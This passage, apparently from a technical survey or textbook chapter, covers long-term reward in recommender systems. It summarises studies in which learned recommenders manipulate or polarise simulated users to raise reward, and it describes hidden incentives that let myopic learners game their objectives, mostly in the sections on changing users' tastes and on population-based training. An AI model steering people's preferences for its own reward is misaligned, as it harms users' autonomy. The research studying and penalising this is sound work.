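A two-month live test compared the method with Spotify's earlier system, which gave all new shows the same expected number of return days until their 60-day results came in. For recently released shows, listening over 60 days rose by more than 50% per recommendation seen. Across all shows on the same row of the home screen, 60-day listening per recommendation rose by more than 10%, while first listens fell slightly. These figures count only listening that began with a recommendation in that row, so they do not show how much people's total listening changed. The live version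 ranked shows by their average forecast and did not deliberately explore. The test therefore supports the forecasting method, but the evidence for adding Thompson sampling comes from simulations.

The method assumes that people who receive the same recommendation at different times will respond alike on average, and that new shows will follow the patterns of older ones.

### When a proxy stops tracking the outcome

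A proxy can predict an outcome well in old data and still be a poor target for training. Zhang and colleagues give the example of cholesterol, which researchers may measure in place of later heart disease. A drug could lower cholesterol but harm the heart in another way, and a trial that measured only cholesterol would miss the harm.

In Spotify's first live test, the shows people were most likely to try were often not the ones they kept listening to.

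A short-term proxy can also stop predicting the long-term outcome after a system starts using it. Suppose a recommender promotes shows that many listeners return to the next day, and producers respond by splitting their first episode into two parts, released a day apart. More people will come back on the second day to hear the ending, even if the show is no better and few of them stay. A system trained only on next-day returns will keep promoting these shows.

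Spotify's newer method would correct its forecast for each show as data from the following days came in. But it would make the same mistake with the next split episode, because its starting correlations would still come from shows released before producers changed their behaviour. Learning the new pattern in full would take at least 60 days, because the system needs complete results from some of the new shows. Operators that rely on a proxy, such as a chat service that uses emoji reactions to predict whether people will return, therefore also have to keep measuring the real outcome.

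### Retention as the reward

A service can also train directly on whether, or how soon, people come back. Pinterest's engineers judged a reward for return visits too sparse and too delayed to optimise directly, but Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has done it. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy trained to shorten the gaps between a user's visits. Someone who starts opening the app every 12 hours instead of once a day makes 20 visits in ten days instead of ten.

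Cai and colleagues argue that credit for a return visit is hard to divide among individual videos, or even among lists of videos. They therefore treat a user's requests for videos as one series that continues across visits, and use reinforcement learning to estimate how each choice affects the later gaps between visits. They report that the method increased retention in live experiments, and Kuaishou adopted it throughout the app.

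This reward is closer to the company's goal than a click, but it brings back the noise that Spotify avoided by looking at one show at a time. People may open an app sooner because of a holiday, a notification or a dull train journey. Training a policy on past gaps between visits also relies on people's routines staying similar, so a change such as the start of a school term could look like an effect of the videos. A shorter gap does not show whether the user was glad to have come back, and longer time windows can reward a system for influencing users as well as for recommending good videos.

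### Exploring with a connected sequence of actions

The policies tested at Spotify and Meta learned about delayed results from data the services had already collected, then chose the options with the highest scores. Such data may contain no example of a useful sequence of actions if the old policy never tried one. Deep exploration can find such sequences by following one experimental plan for many steps.

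Zhu and Van Roy (2023), in *Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems*, illustrate the problem with a user who likes one of two genres. The user gives no feedback until the system has recommended the right genre T times in a row, and otherwise leaves dissatisfied. Their analysis compares several ways of exploring:

- **Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling on immediate rewards** make a fresh random choice at each step, so both need about 2^T attempts on average, like the learner in the earlier chain of positions that chose a direction at random every time.
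- **An upper-confidence-bound method** never succeeds. Each showing of a genre reduces that genre's bonus, so the system keeps switching between the two.
- **Deep exploration** picks one genre at the start and recommends it until the user leaves. It needs about two attempts on average, however large T is.

To apply this idea to realistic catalogues, Zhu and Van Roy trained a neural network that can produce many plausible estimates of long-term value. When a user arrives, the system selects one of these estimates by drawing a list of random numbers. It recommends whatever has the highest value under that estimate until the user leaves, then draws again for the next visit. A small add-on to the network, called EpiNet, produces the different estimates, which avoids training many separate networks.

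The researchers compared deep exploration with methods that explore one step at a time. All the systems learned long-term values, so they differed mainly in how they explored. The experiments used the two-genre example, a simulated online shop built from real shopping data, and a simulator in which the system recommended lists of items to several users at once. The table gives the average reward per visit.

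| Simulated setting | Epsilon-greedy | Best other single-step method | Deep exploration with EpiNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two genres | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.71 |
| Online shop, training users | 1.07 | 9.42 | 16.64 |
| Online shop, new users | 0.95 | 8.78 | 13.83 |
| Lists of items, training users | 94.8 | 121.3 | 147.3 |
| Lists of items, new users | 112.2 | 125.5 | 178.9 |

With the users it was trained on, deep exploration earned about 77% more than the best single-step method in the online shop and 21% more in the list simulator. It also did better with new users, which suggests that it learned something general about what people wanted.

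These were all simulations, so the results show that deep exploration can find valuable sequences when users behave as the simulator predicts. The system's descriptions of users and items stayed constant, although its record of their interactions changed. In the two-genre example, the user's preference never changed either, so one successful visit was enough to learn it. If real users' preferences changed between visits, the system would have to explore again.

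A live service would also have to consider the users who receive the unsuccessful sequences. With two genres and T = 10, half of all users would get ten unsuitable recommendations in a row on their first visit, and some might not return.

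## How a long time window can reward changing the user

In Zhu and Van Roy's two-genre example, the user's preference never changed, so the system only had to discover it. Real users' tastes change, partly in response to what a service recommends. A system whose reward covers many visits can therefore increase that reward by finding out what people already like, or by moving them towards tastes that yield more of it.

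### A taste worth changing

Suppose a video app has a user who likes cooking videos. A visit earns an average reward of 0.5 if the app recommends cooking videos and 0.4 if it recommends celebrity gossip. But if the app recommends gossip on ten visits in a row, the user acquires a taste for it, and every later gossip visit earns 0.7. The table shows the total reward from two simple policies.

| Visits so far | Always cooking | Always gossip |
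|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 18.0 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 67.0 |

Pushing gossip earns 0.1 less per visit than the other policy for the first ten visits, then 0.2 more per visit. The two policies have equal totals after 15 visits, and pushing gossip is ahead from then on.

With a discount factor γ and no fixed end date, the cost and the gain are

cost = 0.1 × (1 + γ + … + γ⁹) = 0.1 × (1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ)

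gain = 0.2 × (γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + …) = 0.2 × γ¹⁰/(1 − γ)

The gain is larger when γ¹⁰ is more than 1/3, which means γ is above about 0.896. At that value the effective horizon is 9.6 visits, shorter than the ten visits of pushing, but a third of the total weight still falls after the tenth visit.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result for a person whose preferences can switch once, permanently, in response to a system's action. If the average reward after the switch is higher than the best the system could earn without it, then over a long enough horizon the best policy is to cause the switch, however much reward is lost at first. In the gossip example, even if the first ten visits earned nothing, the total reward from gossip would catch up after 35 visits.

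A system still has to discover that changing the user works. Under epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 and two items, an app that currently favours cooking picks gossip on 5% of visits. The chance of ten gossip visits in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹³. If a billion people made 100 visits each, the chance of even one such run would be less than 1%.

An A/B test can produce an unbroken run of gossip recommendations from the first visit. If one arm always recommends gossip, every user in that arm has received ten of them by their tenth visit. This can happen unintentionally if the arm contains a new ranking model that happens to favour gossip. The result then depends on how long the test lasts. With one visit a day, gossip trails 6.8 to 7.0 after two weeks but leads 16.6 to 14.0 after four.

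The tiny probability under epsilon-greedy depends on the assumption that only ten gossip videos in a row can change the user's taste. If each video changed it slightly, the system could learn from scattered random choices.

### Four conditions

Training is likely to produce a policy that changes users because this pays only if four conditions hold:

1. **Influence is possible.** The system's choices can change what people like or do, and the change lasts.
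2. **The payoff falls inside the window.** In the example, the reward has to cover more than 15 visits, or γ has to exceed 0.896.
3. **The learning method credits the change.** It has to link the later reward to the earlier recommendations. Spotify's podcast system counts only later listening to the show it recommended, so it would give no credit to a podcast that made someone more receptive to other shows.
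4. **Exploration reaches it.** The logs or test arms have to contain the actions that cause the change, or enough steps towards it for the system to learn from.

If a system can influence users but doing so does not increase its reward within the window, changing users is only a side effect. If it does, the reward favours changing users, but a particular training process may still fail to find a strategy that does this. An A/B test makes such a strategy easier to find because everything that happens to the people in an arm during the test counts towards that arm's result, so the test does not have to trace reward back to individual recommendations.

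### Ordinary regret and policy regret

Regret compares a system's reward with what the best fixed choice would have earned. When users react to the system, "would have earned" can mean two different things, which Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, separate. Ordinary regret keeps the history that actually happened and changes one choice at a time. Policy regret supposes that the system had made the alternative choice from the beginning, so that users had reacted to that instead. Written in terms of rewards, the definitions are

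ordinary regret = max over y of the sum over t of [r_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y) − r_t(x₁, …, x_t)]

policy regret = max over y of the sum over t of [r_t(y, …, y) − r_t(x₁, …, x_t)]

Here x₁ to x_t are the system's actual choices, y is the fixed alternative, and r_t is the reward at step t, which can depend on everything the system has done so far.

If the app recommends cooking on all 100 visits, it has no ordinary regret, because switching to gossip on any one visit would have earned 0.4 instead of 0.5. The user would not yet have acquired a taste for gossip. Under the stricter measure, policy regret, leaving the user unchanged counts as a loss of 17, because recommending gossip from the start would have earned 67 instead of 50.

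Suppose an app's first recommendation annoys someone so much that nothing it shows afterwards earns any reward. Given that history, every alternative would also earn nothing, so ordinary regret stops growing after the first visit. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm of this kind as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds that ordinary regret has no natural meaning when the environment adapts to the learner. Policy regret, the stricter measure, would count the reward lost because of the annoying recommendation. But it measures only total reward, so it also favours changing the user in ways that raise reward but that the user would not have wanted.

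Low policy regret can be impossible to guarantee. Arora and colleagues prove this with an environment in which the first action determines every later reward, so a system that starts badly cannot recover. There is a remedy if the environment remembers only the last m actions. The system holds each choice for a batch of τ steps, where τ is larger than m, and learns from the average reward of the batch. Policy regret is then at most

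τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

where T is the total number of steps and R(T/τ) is the limit on the original algorithm's ordinary regret over T/τ steps. Longer batches give the algorithm fewer results to learn from, while shorter ones leave more of each batch under the influence of the previous one. For a bandit with a fixed set of options, the best balance gives a limit that grows as T^(2/3), compared with about T^(1/2) for ordinary regret.

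If the user's taste for gossip depended only on the last ten recommendations, a batch of ten gossip visits would average 0.40 and look worse than cooking, while a batch of 50 would average 0.64 and look better. An arm of an A/B test resembles a long batch, since it keeps one policy in place while users adjust. The test also gives each policy to different people, which matters when changes are permanent, because we can't learn what reward a cooking policy would have produced from someone who has already acquired a taste for gossip.

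### Performative prediction

Statistical models raise a similar problem when people react to their predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues works as follows, with illustrative numbers. A person has a 70% chance of clicking when the model predicts 50%, and the chance rises by one percentage point for every ten points added to the prediction. A prediction of 72.2% then matches the true chance. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model stable, because retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. A model that predicts 75% is slightly wrong, since the true chance becomes 72.5%. Yet its average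 squared error is lower, at 0.2000 against 0.2006, because it has made the person's behaviour more one-sided and therefore easier to predict.

Always recommending cooking is stable in this sense. The data come from people who have seen only cooking videos and the occasional gossip video. Cooking earns more with these people, so the retrained system keeps recommending it. Always recommending gossip earns more over 100 visits, but this can't be learned from the existing data. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) makes the same distinction between a stable model, which does well on the data it produced, and an optimal one, which has to beat other models on the data those models would have produced.

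Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) divides the possible improvement into learning, or fitting the population as it is, and steering, or moving the population to where the model does better. The gossip policy earns 0.2 more per visit than cooking once the user's taste has changed, but would earn 0.1 less with the original user, so steering contributes 0.3. A more recent survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), describes the field's aim as finding models that work well on the data they bring about. Steering can serve that aim as well as learning can.

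How much a firm can steer its users depends partly on its market. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a measure of a firm's ability to change its users. A firm that scores low can do no better than optimise for people as they are. In the paper's theoretical model, monopolies score highest, personalisation raises the score, and competition lowers it. If the cooking fan could easily switch to another app, they might leave during the ten weeks or days of gossip, before the payoff arrives.

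### Simulations in which influence pays

Several research groups have tested learning systems on simulated users whose tastes respond to recommendations. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender of political articles. It made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each click earned a reward of 1. The discount factor was 0.999, so a click on the last recommendation counted about 97% as much as a click on the first.

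A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on one from each of the other sources. When a left-wing user received a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing ones tended to rise, up to a maximum of 75%. Likewise, left-wing articles tended to make right-wing users more likely to click on right-wing ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, but they simplified it heavily.

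They trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action on the assumption that the system will choose the best-looking actions afterwards. With left-wing users, the resulting policy went through three phases:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested centrist and left-wing articles to find out what the user liked.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing articles. These got few clicks but strengthened the user's taste for left-wing ones.
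3. In the second half, it mostly recommended left-wing articles and collected the extra clicks.

The policy did the reverse with right-wing users. In this simulation, recommendations did not change centrists' tastes, and the policy gave them what they already liked. It used the same three phases on new users whose starting tastes had not appeared in training.

Polarising users brought little extra reward. A simple policy that recommended at random for ten steps, then stuck with the most successful source, received about as much. Repeated training runs still produced the polarising policy. The comparison slightly understates the value of influencing users, because the random phase also included some opposing articles and so polarised some users by chance.

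The experiment shows that a standard algorithm can find and use a way to change people when influence is possible and increases its reward. Finding it was fairly easy here because every opposing article had some effect and the system did not need a long unbroken run of them. The results don't show how strongly real readers would react, and Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest repeating the test with more realistic users and longer sessions.

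#### Penalising changes that go beyond "safe shifts"

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) also tested a safeguard in a simulation. The researchers represented each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle. Users chose items from lists, usually ones close to their taste, and their tastes drifted towards tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy easily. The researchers also made users' choices more predictable in two parts of the circle, so a recommender could gain by moving users there.

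A myopic recommender moved people's tastes somewhat, and one trained on long-term reward moved them much further, concentrating them in one place. To counter this, the researchers defined "safe shifts", changes of taste that they considered unlikely to be harmful. They used two versions. One was no change at all. The other was the change that would happen if the person received random recommendations, which they called a natural preference shift. Their training objective values each item the user picks in three ways:

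objective = value under current taste + ν₁ × value under initial taste + ν₂ × value under natural taste

The experiments gave all three terms equal weight. If a recommender moves a cooking fan towards gossip, it gains on the current-taste term but may lose on the other two. The table shows the average totals for recommenders trained and evaluated with full knowledge of the simulated users' tastes.

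| Recommender | Current taste | Initial taste | Natural taste | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender scored 31% higher than the myopic one by users' current tastes, but the items it led them to were worth almost nothing by their initial tastes. The penalty largely prevented that loss of initial-taste value, but it reduced the current-taste score, which represents engagement, by 30%. This left the long-term recommender with less engagement than the myopic one without the penalty, though Carroll and colleagues call the reduction slight. An operator that cared only about engagement would have no reason to adopt the penalty. Part of the improvement in the final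 column is to be expected, because the penalised recommenders were trained on the sum shown there.

A real service can't observe tastes directly, so the researchers trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of lists and choices to estimate how tastes would change under a new policy. A penalised recommender trained against this model scored 15.52 when evaluated with the users' true tastes, close to the 16.05 in the table. The model understated how badly the unpenalised long-term recommender would do, estimating its sum at 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33, but still ranked it below the penalised one.

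The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which optimizing a recommender for the long term would lead it to change people. Their method also assumes that the rule linking tastes to choices is known, although it performed reasonably well when they made that rule slightly wrong. The definition of "natural" is debatable, since a stream of random videos is itself an influence. A penalty based on that definition can also discourage changes that people would welcome.

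#### Users who react to the recommender

In both of these simulations, people had no strategy for resisting influence. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who use a service less in order to protect their opinions. An opinion is a number between −1 and 1. In the main experiments, each click changes it to

new opinion = 0.25 × original opinion + 0.20 × latest opinion + 0.55 × position of the item

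If the user doesn't click, their opinion drifts back towards its original value. The platform gets a higher reward when an item is close to the user's current opinion. To explore, it tries a random item every 18 steps, and otherwise it repeats whichever item has produced the highest reward so far.

Suppose someone's original opinion is −1, the first random item is at +1, and the person always clicks. Under these settings, their opinion settles at about 0.38, and the platform's reward for the item rises from 0.80 to 0.94. If the platform then tries an item at −1, which matches the original opinion perfectly, it gets a reward of only 0.86 and goes back to the item at +1. Because the person has moved towards the recommendation, the item at +1 now looks like a good match in the logs, and exploring this late doesn't reveal what the person originally preferred.

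The change is unrealistically fast, since the first click alone moves this person from −1 to 0.1. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh chose the settings to make the patterns easy to see.

The study compares three ways of using the service. The opinions of people who kept clicking at a fixed rate changed the most. People who halved their clicking each period eventually stopped using the service, and their opinions returned to where they began. A third group clicked less only when their opinions had moved too far, which gave the best combination of enjoyment and a stable opinion in the experiment with a constant recommendation. When the platform explored, its random items caused sudden changes of opinion among people who were still clicking, but had no effect on those who had stopped.

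This platform changes users' opinions without learning that doing so increases its reward. It records only which item produced the highest reward at a single step, and never compares the long-term results of changing a user's opinions with those of leaving them unchanged.

### Experiments with real users

Researchers who build a simulation decide how easily its users change. Field experiments measure how easily real users change, and the results vary with the platform and the treatment.

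Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not change significantly.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement and moved opinions on some political issues in a conservative direction. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. The researchers attribute this difference partly to accounts that people started following while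 using the ranked feed and kept following afterwards. An experiment that only switches ranking off could therefore miss a lasting change that ranking had already caused.

More targeted changes to a feed can act faster. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to show people on X more or fewer posts expressing hostility towards political opponents. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder.

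Chatbots can also influence opinions, but small covert attempts may have little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. Because the researchers chose the chatbot's aim, the experiment measured how much influence was possible, but not whether a system would learn to influence people.

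Political opinions may also be harder to change than entertainment tastes or clicking habits. Google's long ad experiments found lasting changes in how readily people clicked, and Chen and colleagues found that people engaged with more topics when a recommender encouraged discovery. In both cases, engineers decided what to change or reward.

No public study has shown that a deployed recommender learned to shift people's tastes because doing so raised its reward. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice. Later feed experiments measure effects on opinions, but they don't establish why a ranking system learned to behave as it does. A model could rank divisive posts highly because people already click on them, even if the posts don't change anyone.

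Kasirzadeh and Evans compare the policy a system learned with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two policies would ever make different recommendations, the system is exploiting its influence on users. Researchers can make this comparison in a simulation, where they can switch the influence off, but not on a live service.

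A live experiment could come close to showing that a long time window rewards changing the user. Engineers could train two policies that differ only in whether they receive credit for later visits, then assign them to random groups of users. Afterwards, both groups would receive the same recommendations for a while, as in Google's ad studies. If the groups' choices still differed, the policies would probably have changed the users' tastes in different ways. The engineers would then have to show that the long-term policy earned more because of this change, not because it had learned more about what people already liked.

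### When a change of taste is welcome

If the opening example used jazz instead of gossip, the same numbers would fit a listener who finds jazz difficult for ten sessions and then comes to love it. Many people would be glad of that change. Even the change towards gossip may be harmless if it only replaces one light entertainment with another and the person is happy with both.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with two examples that share the same mathematics. In the first, a recommender can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He dislikes this at first, so the system loses 100 points, but the exposure turns him into a believer who values each further exposure at 100 points. Leaving him alone earns 10 points a step. Influencing him therefore earns less than leaving him alone over two steps (0 points against 20) but more over three (100 against 30). In the second, an AI personal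 trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired. She resents the first nudge, then feels energised and wants more. The rewards at each step are the same as in Bob's case.

Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana. No rule based only on these rewards can do both. The paper compares eight possible objectives, and each either permits some unwanted influence or rules out some that people would want. They include the following:

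- **Judge each step by the person's preferences at the time.** This is roughly what a recommender does when it adds up clicks over many visits. It favours both the conspiracy theories and the exercise.
- **Judge everything by the person's initial preferences.** This protects Bob, but it also leaves Diana on the sofa. If Bob already believed in conspiracies, it would favour keeping him that way, even if he later began to have doubts.
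- **Judge everything by the person's final preferences.** People often understand their interests better in hindsight, but this gives the system a reason to produce a person who will approve of whatever it did.
- **Judge by the preferences the person would have developed without the system.** This resembles the natural-shift part of the 2022 penalty. It allows for ordinary change, but gives no credit for helping someone develop in a way they would not have managed alone.

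In the gossip example, the better policy depends on whether the scores use the user's changing tastes or original taste. With changing tastes, the gossip policy leads the cooking policy by 67 to 50 over 100 visits. If the original taste would have gone on valuing gossip at 0.4, cooking leads by 50 to 40 when scored by that taste.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule under which a system may influence someone only if every version of that person who could result would consider the policy at least as good as doing nothing. The rule would allow a music service to introduce a listener to jazz if both the present listener and the future fan approved. But it rules out any action for Bob or Diana, because each has a possible self who objects. A tutor or fitness coach that followed the rule strictly might be unable to help at all.

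Their model leaves out what people want to become, unless that shows up in how they rate the system's actions. Diana may have signed up for the trainer because she knew she would resist when tired. Her request is a reason to nudge her that doesn't apply to Bob, and a service could record it separately from her reactions to each nudge. The service would also need to let her withdraw the request later, since her reasons for wanting to exercise may also change.

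## Why a short horizon does not always prevent this

Training only on immediate reward, by setting γ to 0, does not always stop a system from changing its users' tastes. It can help, because changing tastes often lowers reward at first and raises it only later. In the cooking and gossip example, a myopic learner would keep recommending cooking, because a gossip video gets less reward until the user's taste has changed. But some influence raises reward immediately, and even when it doesn't, training at γ = 0 can still produce a policy that gives up reward now for more later.

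### Influence that pays at once

A misleading headline can get a click today but make the reader trust later recommendations less. Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that a myopic learner will favour this kind of clickbait, while a learner with a longer horizon can account for the lost trust. They note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

Push notifications are an even simpler case. *Should I send this notification?* (2022), which describes Twitter's system, explains that the best policy at γ = 0 is to send every notification. Recipients may learn to ignore notifications, switch them off or delete the app, but none of that affects the immediate reward.

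Lengthening the horizon can remove one kind of influence and introduce another. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, influencing someone loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero, while doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence has the higher total only if the horizon is 6 to 15 steps.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

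Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied influence that costs reward now and pays later, which myopic training ought to prevent. Their title refers to what is here called induced shift, a change in users or surroundings that the system itself causes. They distinguish three things that people often run together when they say that a system "has an incentive" to do something:

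- **Present:** the behaviour would improve the system's measured performance.
- **Revealed:** a particular learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. If it would not, the incentive is hidden from that learner.
- **Pursued:** the learner actually behaves that way.

Suppose a news site can predict some readers' clicks better than others'. Its accuracy would rise if the unpredictable readers left, so there is an incentive to drive them away. This incentive may be hidden from a myopic learner, because its training ignores which readers come back. Comparing several learners over a longer period could reveal the incentive, but the learners might still not act on it if it is too hard to work out which articles drive those readers away.

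Whether an incentive exists depends on the task and the performance measure, but the learning method also affects whether the system's behavior reveals it. Engineers can therefore change what a system learns to do, possibly by accident, by changing the learning method but not the reward.

A complicated system might fail to pursue a revealed incentive just because it had too little training. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

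### A game against one's past self

One of the tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, which it can't observe. The table shows its reward at each step.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
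| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the previous move was, defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next step's reward by 1. Cooperating is therefore better only if the discount factor γ is above 0.5. A myopic learner should always defect, even though constant defection earns −0.5 per step and constant cooperation earns 0.

In this test, cooperation counts as failure because it stands for giving up reward now to create a more profitable situation later, as the gossip policy does.

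The learner's policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with γ set to 0, using REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a move more likely when a high reward follows it. Without an outer loop, the learner passed the test by learning to defect.

The other test uses ordinary prediction. The learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and training reduces its squared error. The best prediction for the current round is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. This trick adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes the other number's variance from the next round's error. Standard training passed this test too, because its predictions did not exploit the trick.

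### Population-based training

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a slower process that chooses among learners or their settings. They used population-based training, an existing method for tuning machine-learning systems, which repeats four steps:

1. A group of learners trains in parallel for a fixed number of steps, called the interval.
2. The program ranks them by performance. In the game, it used only the reward on the interval's last step.
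3. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including everything those learners have learned.
4. It makes small random changes to each learner's settings, in this case the learning rate.

Each learner still trained with γ = 0, yet with large populations they often failed both tests. In the game, the payoff table shows why. If a learner cooperates with probability c, its average reward is

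c − 0.5c − 0.5 = 0.5c − 0.5

The first term depends on the learner's previous move and the second on its current one. A learner that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05, while one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45. Training within each learner favours defection because it compares individual moves. The outer loop favours learners that cooperate because it compares whole learners, and each learner's previous move came from much the same policy as its current one.

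The result depends on which process is stronger. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, and found that cooperation took hold only when the population was large enough and the interval short enough. Shorter intervals led to more cooperation because the outer loop acted more often. Larger populations did too, because they were more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner for the program to copy.

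Cooperation can persist even when the interval is a single step. Krueger and colleagues describe five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 0.5 while the others earn 0, so the program replaces one of the cooperators with a copy of the defector. On the next step, the copy earns 0.5, but the original defector earns −0.5 because its previous move was a defection. One step later, both defectors earn −0.5 and the cooperators still earn 0, so the program starts replacing defectors with cooperators.

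Another experiment, meant to separate the possible causes, used REINFORCE in the outer loop to raise the total reward over each interval. This produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. An outer loop can therefore undo myopia by adding up reward over time. Population-based training can also undo it by ranking learners on a single reward, if that reward depends on what each learner did earlier.

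### Q-learning without an outer loop

Even without an outer loop, a myopic learner can fail the game. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning with γ = 0 and epsilon-greedy exploration (ε = 0.1). In this game, setting γ = 0 means that the learner keeps an average of the rewards that followed each move.

If the previous move were cooperation as often as defection, defection would have an average payoff of 0 and cooperation −0.5, so the learner would defect. But when a learner usually repeats its last move, its cooperative moves mostly follow cooperation and its defections mostly follow defection. In the runs that failed the test, both averages stayed near −0.07. Given the payoff table, this means about 93% of cooperative moves followed another cooperative move, but only about 43% of defections did. Cooperation looked as good as defection because it more often followed a cooperative move, which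 raises the payoff of either choice.

The error persists because the two averages update at different speeds. While the learner is cooperating, an occasional random defection earns 0.5 and raises the average for defection. Once that average exceeds the one for cooperation, the learner switches to defecting, soon earns −0.5 repeatedly, and the average for defection falls again. The learner rarely cooperates while it is defecting, so the average for cooperation hardly changes and the learner returns to cooperating. It explores too rarely to separate the effect of the present move from that of the previous one.

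In three of the first five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Across all 30 runs, including those five, ten failed in this way, and the behaviour persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. The researchers had set the initial previous move to cooperation and given the learner one invented memory of a defection that had earned −0.5. Without this preparation, it always learned to defect. So γ = 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but we can't infer from this experiment how often real systems would fail.

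Economists have found a closely related effect between separate learners. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analysed two Q-learners that cannot remember past moves. Each has two dollars and can put them into a shared pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 before the players split it equally. Each player earns more by keeping its money, whatever the other does. Yet the learners can settle into cycles in which they mostly cooperate, if their exploration rate ε is below

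1 − √((2 − g)/g)

This limit is about 18% for g = 1.2 and 67% for g = 1.8. It does not depend on γ, so making the learners myopic would not remove the effect. Banchio and Mantegazza proved the result for a smoothed version of the learning process in which both learners start with the same estimates. Their simulations of the original algorithm also produced cooperation.

The cause is again that estimates for rarely chosen actions change slowly. The effect disappears with enough exploration. It also disappears if the algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, which it can do if it learns what the other action would have earned. These learners respond to each other and not to their own past, so the result supports Krueger and colleagues' explanation but does not replicate their experiment.

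### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also tested population-based training on a toy news recommender. The simulation has ten types of reader and ten types of article, and the recommender tries to predict which type of article each reader will click on. Putting an article at the top of the page always makes the type of reader who sees it more interested in similar articles. It also makes those readers visit more or less often, depending on how much the article already interested them. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by learning what readers like, or by ending up with readers who are easier to predict.

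The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time, each with its own copy of the readership. They ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 matching trials without it. In the trials that used it, an outer loop ranked the recommenders by accuracy every ten steps and copied the best ones, but did not adjust their settings.

With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers changed faster, and readers' interests changed both faster and more overall. In these simulations, the readership typically narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

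A more accurate recommender might change its readers more because it shows them more of what they like, so the researchers compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Those with the outer loop caused less change than the others below 60% accuracy and more change above it, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive.

Readers in this simulation change under any training method because the researchers wrote that into its rules. The experiment therefore shows only that an outer loop can speed up and enlarge such changes. Even this finding depended on starting with a roughly equal mix of readers and on that mix changing faster than readers' interests did.

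### Context swapping

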